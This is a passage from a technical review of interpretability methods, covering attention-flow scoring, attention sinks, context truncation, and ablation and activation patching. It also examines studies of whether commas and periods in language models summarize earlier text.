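Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score each contribution by how close it is to the total. If a block's output y is the sum of several vectors z_j, then

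proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the sum of all proximities gives each vector's importance. For z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. The method starts at the final prediction, keeps every connection above a threshold, and repeats the procedure at the vectors those connections lead to. This takes a single run of the model, about 100 times faster than a comparable search by activation patching.

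The measure can miss updates that partly oppose the total. For example, if z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (−1, 1), the sum is (2, 1), and z₂ gets an importance of zero even though it supplied the whole second entry. A head that adds new information to a comma while erasing some of the existing information could therefore be left out of the graph.

### Blocking chosen connections

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) cuts attention connections instead of scoring them. It sets the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, in several neighboring layers at once. The paper tests GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

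Blocking the last position's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

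To study inflow into a period, a researcher could block its attention to "sold" and check whether a probe at the period can still identify the verb. If it can, the information may have traveled through another position, such as "boat". Blocking also increases the remaining attention weights, because the softmax still makes the weights sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become 0, 0.5 and 0.5 when the first connection is cut. Part of any change in the result may therefore come from copying more from the remaining positions. Value zeroing avoids this because it leaves the weights unchanged.

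Some of the information at a position comes from the model's weights rather than the text. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the activation at the last token of the subject and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, close to half were words related to the subject, such as "Marvel" and "Avenger" for "Iron Man". Early feed-forward blocks supplied most of these words. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward blocks at that position in Qwen models.

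### Label words as anchors

The best-known claim that certain tokens collect information through attention comes from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studied prompts with worked examples. Such a prompt might contain "Review: A wonderful film. Sentiment: Positive", a similar negative example, and a new review to classify. The paper proposed that attention gathers information about each example at its label word, here "Positive" or "Negative", in early layers and moves it to the final position in later layers.

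"Label Words Are Anchors" scored each connection by its attention weight times the sensitivity of the model's loss to that weight. In GPT2-XL, connections from the example text to the label words mattered most in early layers, and connections from the label words to the final position mattered most in later ones. Cutting the label words off from all earlier text changed the model's answers substantially in the first five layers, but hardly at all in the last five. Cutting off randomly chosen other words had little effect in either place.

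In another experiment, they ran the examples through the model, discarded most of the activations and kept only those at certain words. The table gives average accuracy on four classification tasks:

| What the model keeps from the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Activations at format and label words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Activations at format words and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
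| The same, best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Format and label words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The label words clearly helped, but the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the information their activations had taken in from the examples. The versions with random words lack the labels, so the model has less evidence of which answers are possible. The plain-text version has the labels, but the model recomputes both the label words and the format words without the examples. The advantage of the stored activations could therefore come partly from format words such as "Sentiment:". Label words alone were not enough, and without the format words the model tended to predict common words such as "the".

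Later studies give the format words a larger role. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that removing them from the examples usually hurt accuracy more than the other deletions it tested. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) compared activations in Llama 3 and Falcon models with the output of a separate model built to represent whole sentences. The activation at the token just before the label, such as the colon, matched that output best, while activations at the label words matched it poorly.

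Attention heads then copied the content from the colon to the label, whether or not the label was correct. The same study also found copying from earlier to later tokens elsewhere in the prompt, so tokens in these models apparently gather content from the preceding token generally, not just when they are label words.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how much of the gathered content affects the answer. They used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn what the labels meant from the prompt. The activation at a label contained the label's identity and the class (such as positive or negative) of the sentence before it. About twenty middle-layer heads moved the class to the label's position, and upper-layer heads matched it against the class of the new sentence. *How do Large Language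 Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) had already proposed this kind of matching process.

Replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class lowered the correct answer's score, relative to its rival, by 2.87 nats. Copying only the keys at the label positions from the changed prompt, over nine upper layers, lowered it by 2.35 nats. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class and length changed the score by only 0.08 nats. Whatever else the label position held about the sentence, only its class had a noticeable effect on the answer. This is good evidence for the weak claim about summarizing, with the class as the single variable. It doesn't support the strong claim, but the task didn't require the model to use more than the class.

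### Attention sinks

The first position of a text is the clearest evidence that a position can receive heavy attention without summarizing the text. In many models, this position always holds a special token that marks the beginning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this token receives almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. Nothing precedes the token, so its activations are the same for every text and carry 0 bits about what follows.

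Such a position is an attention sink. Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing to contribute. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector has the smallest norm, so the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Gao and Gao found that heads that look for matching labels similarly attended mostly to the first position when no label had appeared twice in the prompt.

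*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token attracts so much attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. This happens even though its keys have small norms, as do its values. Its residual stream, however, has an unusually large norm. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B this norm grows abruptly around layer 2, where the sink also appears. Sinks also form in sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on the meaning of the text.

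Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep the streams from mixing too much. Every attention step makes the activations at different positions more alike, and a head that attends to the sink skips that step. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other activations when they removed the beginning token.

If this account is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46 percent of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. These trends support the account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that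 larger models have more specialized heads that are inactive most of the time.

An attention sink can be essential to a model even though it carries no information about the text. In small models trained with a beginning-of-sequence token always in the first position, removing that token eliminated the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Not every sink is empty. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast a shared vector to many positions. Suppose a head gives a sink at least 1 − ε of its attention and its output has a length of at most δ. If no value vector is longer than V, the one at the sink satisfies

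‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, V = 1 and δ = 0.02, the sink's value vector has length at most 0.074. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the updates it causes at different positions point in nearly the same direction.

Fesser and colleagues found both empty and broadcasting sinks in transformers that process images. In one model, empty sinks were concentrated in early to middle layers and broadcasting sinks in deeper ones. Setting the value vectors of empty sinks to zero made little difference, whereas removing what broadcasting sinks contributed changed the model's representations. Replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's, so much of what these sinks broadcast may be generic. The same test would be informative for commas in language models. A comma that broadcasts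 a summary should have long value vectors that also vary with the preceding text.

Punctuation can become an empty sink too. Ferrando and Voita examined Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences and found that the first period in a text behaves much like the beginning token. In all but the first and last few layers, attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing to the period's residual stream, and it functioned as a second beginning token for later tokens. This happened even with the period in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence.

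Importance in their method is relative, so a residual stream vector with a very large norm could make ordinary updates look negligible. Even so, a period that receives almost no relative inflow in most layers is unlikely to hold a summary of its sentence, however much attention it gets later. Weaker sinks are also common. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found them in 11 model families, mainly in middle layers, where they last for a varying number of layers. A researcher who sees many heads attend to a comma in layer 15 would need to check that the comma is not one of these sinks.

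Sinks may work differently in other model designs. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that in diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly revising a whole passage, sinks move between tokens and blocking attention to them does little harm. What those sinks store is still unknown.

### Removing the distant context

Context truncation measures inflow without using attention weights. The researcher records the activation at a token in a long text, keeps only that token and the few before it, and runs the model again. If the activation hardly changes, it depended mostly on nearby text. By the injectivity theorem, it should always change a little, so the researcher measures the size of the change.

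Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such an experiment on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. They took texts from the Pile, a large training dataset, and compared the full and truncated activations at each layer by their cosine similarity. They first subtracted the average activation over all tokens, because a large shared component can hide differences between activations. For example, the activations (103, 4) and (103, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but subtracting an average of (100, 0) from both lowers it to 0.6.

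When only the last five tokens were kept, activations were much more similar to the originals in early layers than in later ones. Similarity declined gradually until about layer 10, then leveled off and rose again in the final layer. Keeping only the current token gave much lower similarity than keeping five, even after the first layer. Early layers therefore seem to use mostly nearby text, but not exclusively, since similarity usually stayed clearly below 1 even with ten tokens.

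A long tail of tokens changed far more than the typical values show. Many of these were punctuation marks or common words such as "and", "of" and "the". With ten tokens kept, punctuation was already substantially less similar to its original after the first layer, and common words were somewhat less similar. Other words and word fragments barely changed.

This is direct evidence that activations at punctuation marks depend more on distant context than activations at most words do, at least in early layers. But the first layer can't summarize much, because it can only bring in information about individual words.

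The team suggests several reasons for the pattern. The model can't interpret a fragment of a word without its neighbors, whereas a comma can start collecting distant information immediately. Commas may also summarize the sentiment of a clause longer than ten tokens. The team also suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on stored content. Early periods and line breaks sometimes become "resting positions" with very long vectors, much like the first period in Llama 2. Truncation moves a period closer to the start of the text and could turn it into a resting position, which would change its activation drastically even if it had held no information about the deleted text.

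Cosine similarity can also exaggerate the difference between commas and nouns. Suppose distant context adds a vector of length 1 to the activations of both, at right angles to the rest of each activation. If the rest has length 3 for the noun and length 1 for the comma, deleting the context gives similarities of 0.95 for the noun and 0.71 for the comma. The comma looks far more dependent on context, although context added the same amount to both. Also reporting the distance between the activations with and without the context would show that both changed by the same amount.

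Replacing the distant text with a different passage of the same length, instead of deleting it, would keep the period at the same position and make it less likely to become an attention sink. The same method could be used to compare how much the activations change at a comma and at the next word. A larger change at the comma would show that more of its activation depends on the distant text, but a probe or a verbalizer would still be needed to determine whether that part reflects the passage's topic, its sentiment or merely its language.

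## How ablation and activation patching measure use

Ablation and activation patching test whether a model uses an activation by changing it while the model is running and recording how the output changes. Attention flow and probes cannot show this. Ablation removes the activation's content, and activation patching replaces it with content from another input. These are the most direct tests of use, but their results can be hard to interpret because the rest of the model reacts to the change.

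### Four kinds of intervention

Zero ablation sets every entry of an activation to zero. In "Maria sold the old boat, and", a researcher could replace the comma's activation after layer 10 with zeros and let the remaining layers run as usual. But zero is an arbitrary baseline. Suppose one entry of the comma's activation is 11 after "sold" and 9 after "bought". Zeroing the entry removes both the difference between these values, which carries the verb, and their average of 10, which may help later layers recognize a comma.

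Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many texts. If the two verbs are equally common, the average here is 10, and inserting it removes the verb but keeps the shared part. If nine texts in ten have "sold", the average is 10.8, and inserting it hardly changes a "sold" text. Resampling ablation inserts the activation from a randomly chosen text. The inserted value is one the model actually produces, but the result varies from draw to draw, so researchers average over several draws.

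Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. If a is the original value, a′ the value in a contrasting text and m their midpoint, then inserting v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the distinction between the two texts, and −1 inserts the contrasting value. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 or 0.8, depending on the mix of texts. Zero ablation has a dose of −10, which goes ten times as far past the midpoint as inserting the value for "bought" would. With all three methods, the data determine the dose, and it differs from one pair of texts to the next.

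In activation patching, the researcher chooses two contrasting texts and copies an activation from the model's run on one into its run on the other. For example, the researcher saves the comma's activation from "Maria bought the old boat, and" and inserts it into the run where "sold" replaces "bought". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations because it can change one property of the text and keep the others fixed.

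The choice of layer also matters. If the researcher replaces the comma's activation only after layer 10, later positions have already attended to the comma's original activations in the first ten layers, and the comma can attend to "sold" again in layer 11. Replacing its activation at every layer prevents both.

A narrower version of patching changes an activation along one direction only. For a direction v of length 1,

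a_patched = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

Patching along a direction v replaces only the activation's component along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Researchers often learn v by gradient descent, choosing the direction whose patch best produces the desired output. The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search.

The last intervention freezes attention. After an ablation, a head that attended to the comma may attend to "sold" instead. To prevent this, the researcher saves the attention weights from the original run and reuses them in the ablated run. Heads that already attended to "sold" still do so, and stopping them requires cutting that connection, as Geva and colleagues did in their study of factual recall.

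### One bit in two places

A small example shows how much these choices matter. Let s be +1 if Maria sold the boat and −1 if she bought it. Suppose a model stores one copy of s at the verb and another at the comma, and its score is the average of the two. The model outputs "sale" if the score is positive and "purchase" if it is negative.

| Intervention on a "sold" text | Copy at the verb | Copy at the comma | Score |
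|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Zero the comma | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch the comma from "bought" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Patch both | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe can read a full bit at either the comma or the verb. Zeroing just one of these positions leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who measures accuracy would conclude that the model doesn't use that position. But zeroing one position changes the score by a quarter as much as patching both does, and patching one changes it by half as much.

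Accuracy can also show an effect at only one position when two contribute. If the verb's copy had a weight of 0.6 and the comma's a weight of 0.4, patching the verb would lower the score to −0.2 and flip the answer, while patching the comma would lower it to 0.2 and leave the answer unchanged.

Effects divide in a similar way in real models. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched activations in Qwen2.5-0.5B while it classified a film review whose sentiment depended on an adjective and a verb. Patching either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The two words were separate pieces of evidence, whereas the comma in the example only repeats information the verb already carries.

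A real comma also has to get its copy of the information from the verb. Patching the verb before that happens changes both copies, so the verb seems to account for the whole effect unless the researcher holds the comma at its original activation.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Replacing the comma's activation in a "sold" text with the one from the "bought" text tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer "sale". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. In denoising, the researcher starts with the "bought" text, patches in the comma's activation from the "sold" text, and checks whether that is sufficient to restore "sale".

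Both directions give the comma half the effect under the averaging rule, but they can give opposite results under other rules. If the score is the larger of the two copies, patching the comma of a "sold" text changes nothing because one copy is enough. Transplanting the "sold" comma into a "bought" text fully restores the score, so the comma is sufficient but not necessary. If the score is the smaller of the two copies, patching the comma takes the score to −1, so the comma is necessary. It is not sufficient, because transplanting it has no effect while the verb still holds −1.

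A summary position should pass both tests, because later computation is supposed to read it in place of the original words. Ablation alone can't distinguish a summary position from an attention sink such as the beginning token. Removing that token can do severe damage, but transplanting its activations from another text would change nothing, because they are identical in both texts.

A position can pass the sufficiency test without having computed the information it carries. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a restored activation includes everything that earlier layers computed for it. If patching in the comma's activation from layer 20 restores "sale", the verb's meaning had reached the comma by that layer, but the model may have computed it at "boat" and copied it to the comma.

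Ablating every earlier position except the comma is a harsher test of sufficiency. It can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the comma's content, because it also removes the text's grammar and any attention sinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining methods. Evidence is strong when patching restores a behavior, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The book also suggests patching unrelated activations as a control. For a comma, these could include the next word's activations.

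### Choosing a metric

Researchers usually score the output by the probability of the right answer, by accuracy or by the logit difference. Probability distorts the size of effects. Suppose the model in the example considers only "sale" and "purchase", and the logit difference between them starts at 6. Zeroing the activation at the comma lowers the logit difference to 3 and the probability of "sale" from 99.8 to 95.3 percent. Patching it instead lowers the logit difference to 0 and the probability to 50 percent. The patch therefore has twice the effect of zeroing when measured by logit difference, but about eleven times the effect when measured by probability.

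This can change which position seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and patched the outputs of feed-forward blocks, five layers at a time, at every position. They compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total at the subject's middle tokens:

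| How they altered the subject | Ratio, by probability | Ratio, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In the second row, the last token is more important than the middle ones when measured by probability but less important when measured by logit difference, even though the model and interventions are the same.

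Measuring a patch's effect by probability also hides components that work against the right answer. If that answer has a probability of 3 percent before a patch, the patch can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda found only one of two such attention heads when they used probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

The logit difference can also be misleading. In a sufficiency test, the model initially gives the wrong answer a higher logit, so the logit difference might be −6, say. A patch that only disrupts the computation may make both answers equally likely, which brings the difference to 0 and looks like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but advise checking each answer's logit separately. They also suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. One is the Kullback–Leibler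 divergence, which compares the complete next-word distributions and so also detects changes outside the chosen pair of answers.

### Only the difference between two inputs

Patching can reveal only what differs between the two texts, because replacing an activation with an identical one has no effect, however important that activation is. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language.

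*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the contrasting prompt "essentially defines the task". The study, which looks at multiple-choice questions, uses one contrast that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content, to trace symbol and content separately.

In the boat example, the "sold" and "bought" texts both mention Maria and an old boat, so the patch would give the same result whether the comma carries all of that shared content or none of it. A researcher testing the strong claim about summarizing therefore needs many contrasts, covering who acted, what changed hands and so on. Patching in a comma from an unrelated sentence would change everything at once, but a large effect would not show which part of the content mattered.

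The size of an effect also doesn't measure the number of bits a position holds. If later layers gave the comma's copy ten times as much weight, patching it would have ten times the effect, although the comma would still hold one bit. If later layers used only the verb, patching a comma that held the whole sentence would have no larger effect than patching one that held only the verb. The effects of patching positions separately also don't reliably sum to the effect of patching them together. When the score is the larger of the two copies, patching either position alone has no effect, but patching both has the full effect. In the factual-recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda found that patching several layers together typically gave a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the separate effects.

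Patching can measure information in bits. A researcher could transplant the comma's activation from texts with, for example, eight equally likely verbs into one fixed text, and measure how well the output identifies the source text's verb. If the output identifies it perfectly, the activation passed on 3 bits. By the data processing inequality, this is a lower bound on what the activation holds about the verb. The result would depend on which part of the output the researcher looks at. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the comma never changes the answer in a "sold" text, so the answer alone would carry 0 bits about the comma's copy, while the exact score would carry 1 bit.

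### Activations the model never meets

An intervention may have a large effect only because it puts the model in a state that no text would produce. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they added noise to word embeddings in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". In ordinary sentences, the attention heads that copy the name gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21.

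When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" instead of adding noise, the heads worked normally and picked out the other name. Restoring the original outputs of the heads that direct the name copying then recovered the full logit difference. With noise, the same restoration recovered only about half, so the noise had evidently damaged more than the information it was supposed to remove.

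Patching from a natural text is safer, but it still creates unnatural combinations. No sentence produces a run with "sold" at the verb and "bought" at the comma, so the score of 0 in the example describes a situation that the model never faces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the adjective and the verb of a film review at layer 14 of Pythia-410M, the output changed 1.2 times as much as when the entire input was replaced. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that such interaction effects grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. It also credits *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) with showing that unnatural activations are common across several kinds of intervention and that some are harmless.

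*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a useful control for work on single positions. It measured how far each intervention moved the activation at the position of interest and at the position right after it, and compared both shifts with the natural variation between texts. The shifts were about the same size, but only intervening at the first position markedly changed the model's reported confidence. General disruption therefore probably doesn't explain the effect, though shifts of equal size can still disrupt the model by different amounts if they point in different directions.

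### Later components that compensate

A small effect can also be misleading, because later layers can compensate for what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They compared an attention layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the answer's logit when everything else stays fixed, with the total effect of removing it. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost direct effect. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, and others call it self-repair.

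*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

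Part of the repair is a side effect of normalization. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up what remains, including the other components' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always reduced the norm, while resampling did so 91 percent of the time, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

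Ahmad and colleagues argue that the rest is not a reaction to damage at all. In their account, some later components always push against an earlier one. If the earlier component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false, by setting one or two important neurons to different doses and measuring the contribution of components further on:

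E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range, whereas a component that switched on only after serious damage would not follow a straight line. The evidence comes mainly from one task at one answer position, and the researchers selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ for other tasks, positions or components.

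None of these studies removed the whole activation at an earlier comma, so the figure of 70 percent doesn't carry over to summary positions. The more obvious danger there is that after the comma is ablated, later tokens attend to the original words instead, which would make the comma look unimportant even if the model normally relies on it.

### Directions that open a new route

Patching along a learned direction can make a position look important when it isn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a tiny network. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), from an input x, and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Because the second value is always zero, the output is always x and the information travels through the third value, though changing the second could change the output. The first value varies with the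 input but has no effect on the output.

Patching from x = −1 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two values changes the second value as well as the first, because the inputs differ in the first. The hidden values become (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as if the patch had changed the third value. The activation along this direction differs between inputs and controls the output when patched, but the network doesn't use this direction.

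Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They learned a direction for the order of the two names within the hidden values of one feed-forward block, at the last token. They did the same for the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name:

| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
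|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the feed-forward block, removing the part that later computation doesn't use eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that other researchers dispute how common such illusions are in practice.

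Even in the residual stream, patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz learned directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models and compared patching each direction with patching the whole activation. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect in 16,489 combinations (90 percent). At layer 10, at the verb of the film review, patching the whole activation moved the answer 9 percent as far as replacing the input did, while patching the learned direction moved it 86 percent as far.

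For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the other way. Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) and the output depends equally on both entries, with weights (1, 1). Patching the whole change moves the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves it by 1.207, because this also shifts the second entry, which is the same for both texts. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by −0.207.

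Most of the excess came from training the directions to change the output as much as possible. In the last layer, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, these directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the median deviation was 3 percent.

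Freezing attention removed nearly all of the excess at the verb in layer 10, so the learned direction there had worked mainly by drawing later attention to the verb. Across all combinations, freezing removed 58 percent of the excess, while patches of the whole activation kept 90 percent of their effect. But freezing can also hide a real contribution, since a comma may help determine where later heads attend. The more basic check is to patch the comma's whole activation as well. If that has no effect, a large effect from a learned direction is poor evidence that the model uses the comma.

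## Intervention studies of commas, periods and question marks

The idea that punctuation summarizes earlier text comes largely from a 2023 paper by Tigges and colleagues. They replaced the activations at commas while a language model predicted how a character in a story felt. This changed the model's answer about as much as replacing the activations at the words before the commas. They called this pattern the summarization motif. Later studies looked for it in statements of fact and logic puzzles, with mixed results. All of these studies leave the punctuation in the input and change only activations, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation and words from the text.

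### Sentiment at the word "movie"

In their first example, which involves a noun, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". They then looked for the attention heads that make words like "great" more likely than words like "terrible".

Three of the four most influential heads read mainly from the adjective and the verb, which means much of the information took a direct route. But two heads in layer 7 copied sentiment from those words to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there. This indirect route was a small part of the mechanism, since patching what the two copying heads sent along it shifted the logit difference by 7 and 4 percent.

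### Commas in stories about two people

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model Tigges and colleagues found that could do the task. In a typical story, John "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", while Mary loves parties and joins them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the text stops at "John feels very", where the model should prefer "nervous" to "excited".

The most influential heads at the final position attended mostly to the second "John" and to "feels". Several heads at those two positions attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties". Tigges and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, so this comma was not simply an empty attention sink. Information about John's attitude therefore seems to move from "hates" to the comma, then to the second "John" or "feels", and finally to the last position.

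To measure the commas' share, they patched in activations from a story in which John loves parties and Mary hates them. They froze the attention weights and replaced only the value vectors:

| Positions with replaced value vectors | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both opening phrases, including their commas | −75% |
| The same phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

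This is strong evidence that the model uses the information at the commas. The two smaller effects add up to the larger one, as if the phrases and the commas each held a copy of the attitude and the model averaged them. The commas are one of at least two routes for this information, because patching the original words alone also had a large effect. Some of the 38 percent may be indirect, since positions after the comma can pick up the changed attitude from "hates" and pass it on.

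Even patching the full phrases did not remove the whole logit difference. One likely reason is that each sentence repeats the attitude after the comma, in "avoids them" or "joins them". The reported patches do not seem to have included those words.

The experiment doesn't show that the commas hold more information than their neighbors. Patching two commas had about the same effect as patching two whole phrases, but the figure for the phrases combines "hates" with "parties", and "parties" has almost the same prefix as the comma. Patching "parties" alone, or the "and" after the comma, would have been a fair comparison.

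Because attention was frozen, the experiment also can't show whether the model would manage without the commas by attending to "hates" instead.

The stories also contain very little information for a comma to summarize. In each story, one person loves parties and the other hates them, so given their names, one bit determines the whole story. Patching the commas changes only that bit.

The commas probably also hold information about whose sentence they are in. Heads at the second "John" attend to the comma in John's sentence and not to the one in Mary's, so the keys at the two commas must differ accordingly. This experiment can't measure that information, because both versions of the story use the same names in the same order and frozen attention keeps the keys from affecting the result.

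### Periods and distance

In another version, the opening sentences ended with a period, as in "John loves parties." Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each one, for example about John's red hat, and compared the effect of patching the periods with the effect of patching the words before them:

| Irrelevant tokens after each sentence | Effect of periods divided by effect of words |
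|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 tokens in between, the periods mattered 15 percent more than the words. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summarizing could become more important as models handle longer texts.

The ratio alone doesn't show that the periods have a larger effect as the distance grows. If the effect of the words fell from 40 to 10 percent while the effect of the periods stayed near 11.5 percent, the ratio would rise from 0.29 to 1.15. The paper doesn't report the two effects separately. Periods keeping their influence while words lost theirs would still be interesting, but it would not mean that the model stores more at the periods.

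Even with no irrelevant text, the periods had a surprisingly small effect. It was less than a third of the words' effect, whereas the commas in the earlier stories had almost as much effect as the words. Distance may explain part of this gap, because "and avoids them whenever possible" separates each comma from the next sentence. The gap could also come from a difference between commas and periods, and the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

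### Commas in film reviews

Tigges and colleagues then used natural text, one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent.

They removed information in two ways. One was to ablate each activation along a single "sentiment direction", which they had learned from simple template reviews with distributed alignment search. The other was to replace the whole activation at every comma with the average comma activation for that layer:

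| What they removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, every token | 71% | 38 |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 |
| Whole activation, commas only | 17% | 19 |
| Random directions, every token | under 1% | under 1 |

The paper's abstract reports these results as shares of the model's above-chance accuracy. Removing the sentiment direction eliminates 76 percent of that accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminates 36 percent. Guessing between two labels gives 50 percent accuracy, so a model that starts at 100 percent is 50 points above chance. A drop of 38 points is 76 percent of that margin, and a drop of 18 points is 36 percent. The claim that commas account for nearly half of the effect comes from comparing 36 percent with 76 percent.

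The commas account for only a quarter of the effect when it is measured by logit difference (18 out of 71). This is a better estimate than the one based on accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. The 50 percent baseline is also an assumption. If the damaged model always answered "positive", its accuracy would equal the share of positive reviews in the selected set, which may not be half.

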